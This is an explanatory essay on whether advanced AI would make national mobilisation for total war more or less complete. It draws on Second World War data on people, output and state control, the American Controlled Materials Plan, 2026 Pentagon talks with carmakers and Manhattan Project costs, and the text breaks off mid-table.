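# How advanced AI would change total war and national mobilisation

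## What total war is and how mobilisation is measured

In a total war, a state mobilises most of its society and treats the enemy's society as a target. The two world wars are the usual examples. Governments conscripted millions of men, switched civilian factories to weapons, rationed food and set scientists to work on military problems. They also used blockades and bombing against enemy civilians. Mobilisation means moving people, output and research from civilian to war use, by payment or by compulsion. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might change it a great deal, because people have usually been among the scarcest resources in a mobilised country, and AI can do some of what people do. Whether a war fought with AI would mobilise societies more or less completely than the world wars did depends partly on how mobilisation is measured.

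The term "total war" comes from France during the First World War. *Controversy* (Segesser, 2014), an encyclopedia article on the history of the idea, traces it to Léon Daudet, a writer of the far-right Action Française, who used it in 1916 to describe how the struggle was extending into industry, trade, finance and law. Georges Clemenceau, on becoming prime minister in November 1917, promised a *guerre intégrale*, a war without limits or compromise. English translators render both phrases as "total war", although Daudet was describing how much of a society the war involves and Clemenceau how far the war should go.

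For a long time writers linked the phrase "total war" mainly to Erich Ludendorff, one of Germany's top commanders in the First World War, and his book *Der totale Krieg* (1935). *The "Total" War*, a 1936 English pamphlet that gives the substance of the book, describes a war that involves whole peoples, both as participants and as targets. Ludendorff wanted the state to call up every able-bodied man from about the age of twenty, and he complained that in 1914 Germany had left 5.5 million such men untrained. He also wanted one supreme commander and an economy as self-sufficient as possible. He thought politics should serve war, the reverse of what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had taught.

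Much of the book is an antisemitic and anti-Catholic conspiracy theory about the defeat of 1918. Ludendorff claimed that Jews and the Church had caused it by destroying the "spiritual solidarity" of the German people, which he ranked above any material preparation. Sir Herbert Lawrence, a former chief of staff of the British Army in France, replied in the pamphlet's foreword that the army lost first and morale broke as a result.

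Later historians kept the term but divided it into components. Stig Förster, who helped run a long series of conferences on the subject, identified four: total war aims, total methods of warfare, total mobilisation and total control. Segesser reports that Förster thought no real war could have all four in full, and treated total war as an ideal type, a pure case against which to compare actual wars. A war can have some components without others. Australia in the First World War interned enemy aliens and centralised economic decisions, yet saw almost no fighting at home. Mark Neely and James McPherson disagree about whether the American Civil War was total, but to some extent they are arguing about different components. Neely rejects the label because nobody systematically erased the line between soldiers and civilians, while McPherson accepts it, partly because of how far the two societies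 mobilised.

The same thing happens in writing about AI. An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, treats a war as total when the boundary between civilians and soldiers breaks down, and leaves mobilisation out of the definition. That definition is legitimate, but a war could meet it even if a state attacked civilians with autonomous weapons and asked almost nothing of its own population. The effect of AI on mobilisation concerns Förster's last two components. War aims and attacks on civilians matter to it when they change what a state can take from its own society, for instance when the threat of annihilation makes people accept greater demands, or when bombing destroys factories.

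### Four measures

Four things can rise or fall separately:

- People. The usual measure is the military participation ratio, the share of a population serving in the armed forces. It leaves out workers in arms factories, so the share of the workforce in uniform or war industry is a useful companion.
- Output. The military burden is military spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP).
- Research, meaning the share of a country's scientists, research money and (now) computing capacity that goes to military problems. No standard series exists for the Second World War.
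- State control of allocation: how far the government, and not buyers and sellers, decides who gets workers, materials and factory space. This has no single number either. One has to look at whether the state assigns people to jobs, rations goods or tells suppliers whose order to fill first.

The best comparative figures for people and output come from the economic historian Mark Harrison. The table takes troop numbers and military burdens from *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998) and workforce shares from *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988).

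| | Armed forces at peak | Share of 1938 population | Peak military burden | Workforce in uniform, 1943 | Workforce in war industry, 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.4 million (1945) | about 9% | 45% (1944) | 16% | 19% |
| Britain | 5.1 million (1945) | about 11% | 55% (1943) | 22% | 23% |
| Germany | 9.5 million (1943) | about 13% | 70% (1943), probably 75% in 1944 | 23% | 14% |
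| Soviet Union | 12.2 million (1944) | about 7% | 61% (1942 and 1943) | 23% | 31% |

The population shares are Harrison's troop numbers divided by prewar populations, with Austria counted in Germany. The Soviet share is misleadingly low because by 1942 Germany had occupied territory where 62 million of the 167 million Soviet citizens of 1938 had lived. Soviet forces that year were nearly 11 per cent of the other 105 million. The British burden is a share of net national expenditure and the others are shares of gross national product, which makes Britain look slightly more mobilised than it was.

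The war burden is measured as a share of GDP, so it also rises when GDP falls. In Harrison's figures, the Soviet burden rose from 17 per cent in 1940 to 61 per cent in 1942, while Soviet GDP shrank by about a third. If GDP had stayed at its 1940 level, the war spending of 1942 would have been around 40 per cent of it, so roughly half of the rise came from the fall in GDP. Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov make a related criticism in *That is why Mark Harrison is "right and wrong"*. They argue that economic circumstances, often the wartime loss of GDP, did more than the political system to determine how far a country mobilised.

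The measured burden of war also depends on whether American weapons used by Britain are counted as British or American. Harrison calculates the burden both ways, as a share of national product net of depreciation, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. If the burden includes everything a country used, which measures national priorities, Britain peaked at 57 per cent and the United States at 47. If it includes only what each country financed from its own production, which measures domestic effort, the United States ranks higher, at 54 per cent to Britain's 47.

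A high burden does not necessarily mean a strong war effort. The United States had the lowest burden of the four and by far the largest arms output. In 1944 it made about $42 billion of munitions, according to an estimate that Harrison reproduces from Raymond Goldsmith, a wartime American planner. Germany, the Soviet Union and Britain together made about $44 billion. Japan devoted 76 per cent of its GDP to the war that year and was close to economic collapse.

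State control corresponds only loosely to the other measures of mobilisation. In 1988 Harrison described a German war economy with large unused reserves, because rival Nazi offices had blocked central direction. By 1998 he had concluded that German civilians had given up a great deal early in the war, and that any slack was in the arms industry. Harrison also notes that the Soviet economy became more mobilised than the British one amid an "administrative shambles", whereas Japan centralised heavily and still mobilised late. The United States relied on contracts and on controls over materials and prices, and never directed industrial workers to jobs.

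### What capped mobilisation

None of these four countries devoted much more than three quarters of its output or half of its workforce to the war. The most basic reason was food. In a poor country a large part of the population farms, and farmers sell food in exchange for manufactured goods. When factories switch to weapons, the towns have fewer goods to offer, so farmers sell less food and the towns go hungry. Harrison calls this kind of mobilisation self-limiting. In the First World War the economies of Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany disintegrated in order from poorest to richest, which fits a material explanation of Germany's defeat in 1918 much better than Ludendorff's spiritual one.

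The Soviet Union was poor but did not collapse in 1941 or 1942. Harrison attributes this to its size, Allied aid, national feeling and coercion, including a procurement system that stopped farmers from withholding food. Britain depended on imported food, but it was rich and well administered enough to ration, grow more at home and keep shipping routes open.

Britain also shows most clearly how the number of workers limits mobilisation. Harrison estimates that each British soldier needed roughly one worker in the defence industries and two more in the civilian economy, producing food, clothing and other necessities for the soldier and the war worker. At that ratio, a country could have at most about a quarter of its workforce in uniform, and about half in uniform and war industry together. In 1943 Britain had 22 per cent in uniform and 45 per cent in the two combined. Any further recruitment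 would have left either the war workers short of necessities or the soldiers short of weapons. Churchill had foreseen this and in March 1941 capped the ground forces at two million, a limit he later raised slightly.

The Soviet Union exceeded the British ratio, with 54 per cent of its workforce in uniform or war industry. In 1941 and 1942 it drafted skilled workers out of arms plants near the front. Harrison thinks it could not have sustained the domestic effort of 1942 for more than a year, and had to relax it somewhat in 1943 to carry on. Germany made the different mistake of fielding more soldiers than it could equip well. It had 23 per cent of its workers in uniform and only 14 per cent in war industry, and the shortfall remained even though 7.5 million prisoners of war and forced labourers were working for it by 1944. After the Allied landings in Normandy, the army began conscripting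 armament workers too. The United States never came near this limit, and its household consumption rose during the war.

Worn-out capital is a slower constraint. Machines, railways, power stations and houses deteriorate, and part of each year's output goes to replacing them. A government can put off replacement and use that output for the war, but not forever. British officials judged investments by whether they would pay for themselves before the war was likely to end. By 1943 Soviet planners were again giving higher priority to steel, energy and transport, because arms production could not continue without them.

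But the evidence for this cap is weaker than for food and labour. Harrison notes that all six great powers in his study finished the war with more machine tools than they started with. The lasting losses were more often in housing, vehicles and ships. Over six years, the neglect seems to have hurt civilians more than it hurt the arms factories.

Supplies from abroad eased all of these limits. Harrison calculates that net imports peaked at 17 or 18 per cent of national income in Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany. These imports were mainly American aid for Britain and the Soviet Union, and plunder for Germany.

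### Three levels of AI and two hypotheses

The effect of AI on these caps depends on how capable it is. At the lowest level, AI helps an engineer, an intelligence analyst or a drone pilot get more done, but the job still needs a person. The next level is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people can, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). It would relieve a shortage of engineers, planners and scientists but do much less for a shortage of welders, farmhands or infantry. The highest level adds robots that do most physical work. Robots do not need food, but they wear out and need energy and materials, so the need to replace capital might become the cap that matters most.

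By late 2026 the leading systems were near the top of the first level. In programming and mathematics they could do long tasks that had previously required skilled people, though people generally still set the aims and had to check the results. No system could do most cognitive work across the economy, and robots that could do most physical work were still a projection. The forecast in The Conversation that people will remain the main combatants and the main victims is about the near future and assumes AI at roughly the first level.

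There are two opposed hypotheses about how more capable AI would affect mobilisation. The first is that AI would raise the limits on how much labour and output a state can divert to war. If machines grow the food, sew the clothes and run the power stations, the state can send the two civilian workers behind each British soldier to the front or into the arms plants. It could also take a much larger share of output before anyone went hungry. AI might speed up administration as well. According to Harrison, the Soviet and American governments both needed about eighteen months to build a coherent system of wartime control. Much of that work was matching scarce inputs to competing orders.

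The other hypothesis is that AI makes mobilisation less complete by removing the need for people. A state whose weapons, factories and laboratories run mostly without human labour has little reason to conscript anyone. If it is productive enough, it may not need to devote an unusual share of output to war either. The American war effort is weak evidence for this, since high productivity let the United States arm itself and much of its alliance with the lowest burden of the four.

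Each hypothesis could be right about a different measure. The military burden and the share of research devoted to war might rise while the participation ratio fell towards zero, which happened in neither world war. The change in state control is harder to predict, because governing a few AI companies and their data centres might take less compulsion than governing millions of workers, but the state might also decide that it has to own them.

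Military thinkers had a similar argument between the wars. J.F.C. Fuller, Giulio Douhet and Basil Liddell Hart looked to tanks, aircraft or small professional armies as a way to avoid another mass infantry war like that of 1914, while Ludendorff expected a still larger mobilisation. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that Ludendorff's prediction was more accurate. Harrison counts more than 43 million soldiers in the great powers' forces in 1944, which supports Ludendorff's view that mobilisation would grow. But the tanks and aircraft of the 1940s needed people to build, crew and repair them, so it is not clear how far this precedent applies to machines that might not.

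## The American war economy, 1940 to 1945

The United States became the largest arms producer of the Second World War, but in 1939 its army had fewer than 200,000 men, and soldiers on manoeuvres carried broomsticks in place of rifles (Gropman, 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). By 1944 the country was building 96,000 aircraft a year. A rich democracy would probably again use the kinds of contracts and material controls that the United States relied on.

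Government consumption and investment rose from 9 per cent of GDP at the start of the war to 44 per cent in 1945, then fell to 16 per cent by 1948, according to Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023). His earlier draft, *Government Purchases and Plant-Level Productivity* (2020), reports that federal spending rose from 8 per cent of GDP to 32 per cent in 1945. The 32 per cent peak looks low beside Harrison's figure of 45 per cent for military spending alone in 1944, so the 2023 series is probably the better guide.

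### Why priority ratings stopped working

Between the wars, Army officers wrote four plans for mobilising industry, the last of them an 18-page document in 1939. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, explains that the planners expected mobilisation to begin on a single day, with a declaration of war, and that President Roosevelt would not accept a plan that gave the military control of so much of the economy. Instead, he set up a series of agencies between August 1939 and May 1943.

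At first the government used priority ratings, which determined whose order a supplier had to fill first. Ratings work while suppliers can fill all their top-rated orders. If a mill can roll 100 tons of steel plate a week but has top-rated orders for 150, it cannot use the rating to decide which 50 tons to leave unfilled. Every procurement officer has a reason to ask for the top rating, because a lower one means waiting, and if the government creates a higher rating, the same officers will soon want that too. An official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the army organisation that built the atomic bomb and had to fight for its own priority, describes a "gradual inflation of priorities" throughout the war.

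The simpler, underlying problem was that the government had ordered too much. Gropman thinks the War Department's contracts were enormously inflated. Locomotive works switched to making tanks when the railways needed locomotives more, and truck plants switched to aircraft, which later caused a shortage of trucks. He quotes the historian Alan Milward, who found that the government had helped to build factories that had no prospect of getting the raw materials they needed. Ratings could not solve this, because they ranked orders without limiting their number.

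### The Controlled Materials Plan

In November 1941 the government began a voluntary scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, in which manufacturers at every level told Washington directly how much material they needed for government orders. It went badly. The scheme was poorly run, and the armed services resented the control it gave to the War Production Board (WPB), the civilian agency that ran war production from January 1942. Another basic problem was that a bolt maker's application, for example, showed how much steel it wanted but not necessarily which tanks or ships would be late if it got less. As late as January 1943, nobody had found a reliable way to establish what materials the approved programmes required, according to *Raw Materials Distribution*, an article published by the US Naval Institute.

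The replacement was the Controlled Materials Plan, which the WPB announced in November 1942 and brought fully into force on 1 July 1943. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so officials could add up the amounts required for tanks, ships and aircraft to see whether the total was possible. Each quarter the WPB divided the expected supply among "claimant agencies", such as the War Department, the Navy Department, the Maritime Commission and the office that supplied civilians. The Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods: Distribution of Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) lists fourteen such agencies by August 1943.

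An example with invented figures shows how an allotment moved through the supply chain. Suppose the War Department wants 1,000 tanks next quarter and each takes 30 tons of steel. For each tank, the company that assembles it buys 22 tons, another company buys 6 tons for the transmission, and a third buys 2 tons for the gears inside the transmission.

| | Steel per tank | Claim for 1,000 tanks | Allotment for 800 tanks |
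|---|---|---|---|
| Tank assembler | 22 tons | 22,000 tons | 17,600 tons |
| Transmission maker | 6 tons | 6,000 tons | 4,800 tons |
| Gear maker | 2 tons | 2,000 tons | 1,600 tons |
| Total | 30 tons | 30,000 tons | 24,000 tons |

The information goes up the chain first. The gear maker sends the transmission maker a bill of materials, a list of what one unit needs. The transmission maker adds its own steel and passes the total to the assembler, which does the same and reports 30 tons a tank to the War Department. The department requests 30,000 tons from the WPB, which compares this with everyone else's claims, finds too little steel to meet them all, and allots the department 24,000 tons.

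The War Department then gives the assembler permission to buy the 24,000 tons. The assembler keeps 17,600 and passes 6,400 to the transmission maker, which keeps 4,800 and gives the gear maker 1,600. All three can now buy enough material for 800 tanks. Under priority ratings, the assembler might have started 1,000 hulls and then found that it had gears for only 600.

Real bills of materials were much longer. Officials allotted 13 categories of carbon steel separately, and one shipyard needed 763 different kinds of steel plate every month. Most importantly, ratings no longer affected deliveries of the three metals. Once the WPB approved a programme, its allotment had the same standing as any other. The army and navy still favoured some of their own programmes when they divided their shares, and in 1944 they gave priority to landing craft for the invasion of Normandy.

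Gropman thinks the plan worked well, although it took up thousands of people and a great deal of time. But war production peaked in November 1943, only four months after the plan took full effect, so most of the build-up happened under the older, messier arrangements. The plan's main achievement was probably to cut the arms programme to what the country could make.

### Who had the last word

The War Production Board (WPB) could compel any producer to accept a war order and could requisition property. The Defense Production Act of 1950 descends from these powers. The WPB rarely needed to use them, because most contracts repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee, usually 4 or 5 per cent. From March 1942, officials negotiated contracts without competitive bidding. The WPB also stopped production of more than 400 civilian goods made with iron and steel, so manufacturers could not keep making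 them instead of taking war work. Around 100 large companies received most of the contracts, and many small ones went bankrupt because they could not get materials.

The WPB lacked authority over the armed services. Donald Nelson, its chairman, let them keep their own procurement and spent much of the war quarrelling with them about civilian needs. The army's supply chiefs opposed making farm machinery, and even spare parts for coal-mining equipment. Nelson replied that workers could not get to a shipyard without cars and buses. The government had to decide how much steel Harrison's two civilian workers behind each soldier needed, and the armed services, which had the most prestige, wanted the amount to be close to zero.

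In May 1943 Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization to settle disputes between the army and civilian agencies such as the War Production Board (WPB). Its head, James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice, started with a staff of ten, while the WPB had about 20,000. His rulings held because Roosevelt backed them. The WPB had far more capacity to plan, but it could not make the army accept its plans.

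### Converting and building factories

The car industry was the biggest target for conversion. It directly employed half a million people when the country entered the war. The last civilian car left the line on 10 February 1942, and war production peaked 21 months later. During the war, carmakers produced more than half of all American aircraft engines, a third of the machine guns, 80 per cent of the tanks and tank parts and all of the army's trucks.

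Much of the preparation for the aircraft output of 1944 came in earlier years. American factories built 5,865 aircraft in 1939 and about 28,800 from January 1940 until the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, or roughly 1,200 a month. In 1944 they built 96,379, about 8,000 a month. Most of the other 179,000 wartime aircraft were built in 1942, 1943 and the first half of 1945. The floor space for aircraft production grew from 13 million square feet before the war to 167 million in 1943, mostly through new construction rather than conversion. Spending on factory building rose from $2 billion in 1940 to almost $8.5 billion in 1942, and began to fall before the end of that year. These figures are from the ninth chapter of Gropman's study, *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996).

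The most famous of the new plants is Willow Run, which Ford built in Michigan. At its peak it produced about one B-24 bomber an hour, according to Stockman, Boudette and Ismay in *Pentagon looks to Ford and GM for help*. John Ferrari, a retired general, told them that this was possible only because the military had designed the bomber for machines that Ford already had. Antena 3's *Ford și General Motors, chemate să producă componente militare* carries his full remark. His account of the design is doubtful, because Consolidated Aircraft designed the B-24 before Ford was involved. But he is right that a factory converts much faster when the new product suits its machines.

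*The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate Change* (Rockoff, 2016) gives clearer dates for two other projects. The Big Inch pipeline carried Texas oil towards the east coast, out of reach of German submarines. The government awarded the contracts in July 1942, workers laid the first pipe in August, and oil was flowing by February 1943. Synthetic rubber took longer. Japan's conquests cut off most natural rubber, and a presidential committee did not settle on a type of synthetic until September 1942. Standard Oil had a plant making one of the main ingredients by May 1943, and by 1944 synthetic rubber had filled the gap.

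### Ilzetzki's study of aircraft plants

More factories and more workers explain a large part of the rise in output. Ilzetzki asks whether the surge in orders also made existing plants more productive. Earlier economists had noticed that aircraft plants needed fewer hours per plane as they built more, and called this learning by doing. But the government placed orders with the plants it expected to deliver quickly, so a plant might have built more because it was already improving.

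Ilzetzki's data come from monthly reports that every aircraft manufacturer had to send to the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 combinations of plant and model. Manufacturers reported the hours of work that went into the last plane delivered each month, including work on subcontracted parts. The military audited the figures frequently because it was paying the costs. Ilzetzki combines these figures with data on equipment to calculate total factor productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used, and adjusts it for how intensively each plant ran its equipment.

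He uses changes in strategy to separate demand from productivity. If the generals decide they need more bombers and fewer fighters, orders rise at bomber plants in general, regardless of how productive each one is. So he predicts the demand on each production line from the monthly output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. His estimate uses only this predicted part of demand.

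On average, a plant's productivity rose by about a third of a per cent for each one per cent rise in demand, which implies that about two thirds of the additional output still required more labour and capital. Some plants were already short of capacity at the start of the war because they ran more shifts, worked longer weeks or were in places where labour was scarce. In the year after a rise in demand, their productivity growth was 60 to 100 per cent higher than that of plants with more slack. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", because a plant with no idle machines to switch on has to find a better way of working to meet an order.

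He also has some evidence on how they did it. Plants under pressure were more likely to replace nearly handmade production with standard parts and assembly lines, though he calls this evidence only suggestive. In the six months after a jump in demand, they moved about 10 per cent of their production hours to outside suppliers, while plants with slack did not. The plants under pressure also lost less working time to absenteeism than plants where people worked shorter hours.

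The method's weak point is the assumption that a national switch to bombers affects a bomber plant only through its orders. A favoured programme could also get more aluminium and parts, and a plant that waits less for materials will look more productive even without any learning. The adjustment for equipment use should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The study is also a working paper about a single young industry, where the average plant dated from 1934 and had a lot of room to improve.

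### Was it a miracle, and is it a model?

Gropman argues that American war production was not a "miracle". Growth looks spectacular when measured from 1939 because the economy was still depressed then. He notes that industrial output rose by 25 per cent from 1941 to 1945, compared with 53 per cent from 1921 to 1925. If the comparison stops in the third year, before war production turned down, wartime growth was higher, at 45 per cent against 38. He attributes the supply of weapons to the conversion of industry and public money for new plants, as the war's share of national output rose from under 2 per cent in 1939 to 40 per cent in 1944. He adds that Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union also did very well, even while being bombed.

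Gropman's comparison is less damaging than it looks, because 1921 was a slump year and his peacetime example therefore has the same flaw he finds in the wartime one. By 1941, American industry had already been expanding for two years. But his explanation of where the weapons came from is convincing, and Ilzetzki's results do not contradict it. Rockoff cites the economist Alexander Field, who found no lasting rise in economy-wide productivity during the war. Aircraft plants could still have improved a great deal while other industries lost experienced workers and had trouble getting materials.

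Rockoff is sceptical for a different reason. He regards the political consensus of those years as unique and doubts that it would recur. In wartime the government quickly settled a lawsuit against oil and pipeline companies, with few penalties, after they argued that it would delay new construction, and it postponed further investigations until the war was over. Apart from the atomic bomb, the big projects he describes also used technology that people already understood. He thinks people exaggerate the importance of idle capacity. Unemployment averaged 6 per cent in 1941, excluding people on government work schemes, and he suggests that a busy factory may be easier to convert than a closed one because its managers and workers are already there. Carmakers used a version of this argument before Pearl Harbor to avoid partial conversion, and he thinks it had some merit even though it was self-serving.

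Gropman's evidence suggests that even this consensus was limited. Workers struck despite no-strike pledges, and War Department officials fed the press false stories about munitions plants closing for lack of materials. Americans largely agreed on winning the war but fought constantly over who should make the sacrifices. Two oceans also separated American factories from enemy bombers. A future belligerent might have neither that agreement nor that protection, which seems a stronger reason for caution than the depressed economy from which the United States started.

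### What AI could have shortened

Planning is the most obvious area where AI could help. The Controlled Materials Plan took eight months to go from announcement to full operation, and much of the work was arithmetic on paper forms. Ordinary software can do that arithmetic almost at once. AI could help with tasks that ordinary software handles badly, such as reconciling the records of thousands of suppliers, estimating the materials needed for a weapon that has never been built, or redoing the plan when an air raid destroys a steelworks. Its plans would still depend on what the agencies requesting materials reported, and during the war those agencies had good reasons to exaggerate their needs. A better plan also would not have persuaded the army to give up steel so that factories could make tractors.

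A planning system could also be wrong about what is possible. In May 1940 Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. The industry built almost twice that number in 1944 alone, because new factories opened and old ones improved. An AI planner that treated capacity as fixed would have made the same mistake, even with more precise calculations.

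AI could also improve design and production methods. If it can do an engineer's work, it could adapt a part to the machines a factory already has, or test the layout of an assembly line before anyone moves a press. Plants might then get some of the gains that Ilzetzki measures without waiting for pressure to force them to look for improvements. Training would speed up somewhat. The aircraft industry grew from under 500,000 workers to more than two million, and an AI instructor could have helped each of them, but they would still have needed practice at tasks such as riveting. AI could help with only part of retooling, because it can design a die or program a machine, but someone still has to cut the die and install it.

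Machine tools, materials and construction would have changed much less. American aluminium production rose almost sevenfold and magnesium production 72-fold, which required smelters and power. AI might have saved little time on the Big Inch pipeline, because only about a month passed between the contracts and the first pipe, and laying the line took another six. There was more time to save on rubber, since nine months passed between Pearl Harbor and the committee's decision. Better technical advice might have shortened that delay, though part of it came from a dispute over Standard Oil's patents. Scenarios in which conversion goes much faster than this generally rely on robots to do the building.

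The 1940s are also a limited guide to AI because the United States began mobilising with more than eight million unemployed people who could do almost any kind of work. AI that matches people only at cognitive tasks would not add workers for physical jobs such as pouring concrete.

### The 2026 talks with carmakers

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that senior defence officials had again turned to Detroit, asking companies including General Motors (GM) and Ford whether they could shift rapidly to defence work. The talks began before the war with Iran, according to ARY News' *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* (2026), but that war then used up large numbers of missiles. Stockman and her colleagues at the New York Times reported that the discussions were at a very early stage and concerned components, not whole weapons. The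 Pentagon had not invoked the Defense Production Act at the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Wants GM, Ford To Build Weapons As Iran War Drains Stockpiles*.

The talks did lead to some production. In June GM and Lockheed Martin, which makes the Patriot interceptor missile, signed a memorandum that named no projects, according to RTVI's *Financial Times*. In August Lockheed turned to GM for parts of the missile's housing, and GM delivered the first batch in 22 days, according to Stone (2026), *Lockheed Martin gets first batch of Patriot interceptor parts from General Motors*. Such parts usually take months. But a complete Patriot still takes more than two years to reach the customer, because many important parts are largely handmade and come from a single supplier, according to Jalopnik's *General Motors Will Build Patriot Missile Parts To Help Spread Freedom*, which draws on the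 Journal's reporting. Making the housing faster helps little if other parts are late. Ford and GM's defence division also won army contracts in July to develop prototype vehicles, initially worth $3.33 million each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Pentagon Reportedly Taps GM, Ford To Strengthen Drone Production*.

The Pentagon is relying on its established contractors for most of the increase in missiles. Lockheed has agreed to raise annual Patriot output from 600 to 2,000 over seven years. Recent agreements for Patriot components guarantee minimum annual purchases, but only if Congress funds them each year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Inks 7-Year Deals With GD, Lockheed on PAC-3, THAAD*.

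In November 2026 the discussions moved on to drones. NDTV Profit's *Detroit Goes To War* reports that GM was considering making motors for them and that officials had also met Ford and the Canadian parts maker Magna, but that nobody had signed a production agreement. *Ford in talks with the Pentagon to supply military vehicles* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Ford confirmed it had held talks about military vehicles and other defence products. The carmakers worried mainly about low profit margins and uncertain demand. In 1942 the government had dealt with both problems by paying companies' costs and forbidding them to make cars, but in 2026 a contract for cheap drones had to compete with the cars that carmakers could still make.

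## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British participation, that built the first atomic bombs. It began with a grant of $6,000 in February 1940 and employed 125,000 people by the summer of 1944. It competed for materials with the production of tanks, aircraft and landing craft, yet it accounted for less than 1 per cent of American war spending. A country can evidently develop a decisive weapon without devoting much of its economy to the task, although this project relied heavily on an economy already mobilised for war.

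### From a warning to a construction programme

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that its nuclei split. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would use fission to make a bomb. He helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt, and Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, raised the matter with Roosevelt on 11 October 1939. Roosevelt set up a committee, which recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for experiments. The government's first payment was $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010).

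For the next two years university laboratories did most of the work, largely with money from private foundations. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences in 1941 gave no assurance that a bomb would be ready in time for the war. That July, a British group called the MAUD Committee reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry. It estimated that building one would take around two years. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the American government's wartime research agency, briefed Roosevelt in October. The president told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start producing one.

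In November a third American review estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. The uranium plants eventually cost about $1 billion.

Roosevelt approved further work in January 1942, and that summer the Army's Corps of Engineers began to take over. Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took charge in September. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, based on a report that itemised $500 million of spending. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* describes even this approval as following from earlier steps, and concludes that no single decision created the project.

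These commitments came well before the evidence to support them. Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium, another material for a bomb. DuPont thought mass production by 1945 was unlikely, but Groves told it to begin design and construction on 1 December 1942, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. To save time, the project skipped pilot plants and went straight from the laboratory to full-size plants. Gosling blames this for intermittent shutdowns and constant troubleshooting. The project tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, about two and a half years after Roosevelt's approval, and American aircraft dropped bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

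### A small part of a very large war

The project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Gosling's total of $2.2 billion matches the spending up to the end of 1946. Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 per cent of the money went on plants for producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, received only 4 per cent. He says the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research.

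The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of GDP at its peak, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). Its spending was highest in 1944, at $939 million. By Harrison's measure, the military took 45 per cent of American output that year, so the bomb accounted for slightly less than 1 per cent of military spending. Over the whole war, the project's share of US war spending was about 0.6 per cent of a total of roughly $300 billion. Wellerstein points out that the B-29 bombers cost more than the atomic bombs they carried. The United States built 3,970 B-29s at about $640,000 each, or $2.5 billion before development costs.

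The Manhattan Project's workforce was also small relative to the country's. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, about 0.2 per cent of the American labour force. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most. Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 people worked on the project before the end of the war, but this figure counts hirings, so it includes anyone who left and returned twice.

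The total is so high because the government let workers leave, even from its most urgent programme. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, turnover among construction workers averaged 20 per cent a month, and three resigned for every one dismissed. Those who resigned left because of illness, better jobs or bad working conditions, and 2 per cent of them complained about wages.

Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, used about 0.9 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States, according to Wellerstein, who cites the physicist Cameron Reed's work on the original records. This is far less than the popular figure of a seventh.

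### Why the project paid for several routes

Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the explosive reaction. The two are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them by a very small difference in mass. By 1942 scientists were considering three ways to do this:

- Gaseous diffusion pushes a uranium gas through barriers with millions of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often, and after many repetitions the gas contains much more uranium-235.
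- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- A centrifuge spins the gas, so that the lighter molecules collect near the centre.

A fourth route avoided separating isotopes. A reactor (then called a pile) turns some ordinary uranium-238 into plutonium, which can be extracted chemically because it is a different element.

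In May 1942 the committee advising Bush recommended pursuing all four methods as fast as possible, because it could not tell which would succeed first. Experts had already changed their minds several times. Many scientists initially favoured the centrifuge, which received much of the early money for separation. The MAUD Committee preferred gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other methods, including plutonium. In the autumn of 1942 the Americans considered committing entirely to electromagnetic separation, but in November a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first.

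Parallel work was attractive because it raised the chance that at least one route would succeed. As an invented example, if each of three routes had a 50 per cent chance of producing enough material in time, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. Funding all three would therefore give an 87.5 per cent chance of success. The real advantage was smaller, since every route depended on the supply of uranium ore and on a bomb design that worked.

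The table shows what each route cost and what it had contributed by August 1945. The cost figures are Wellerstein's and exclude utilities and other facilities that the Oak Ridge plants shared.

| Route | Cost to end of 1945 | Contribution by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant |
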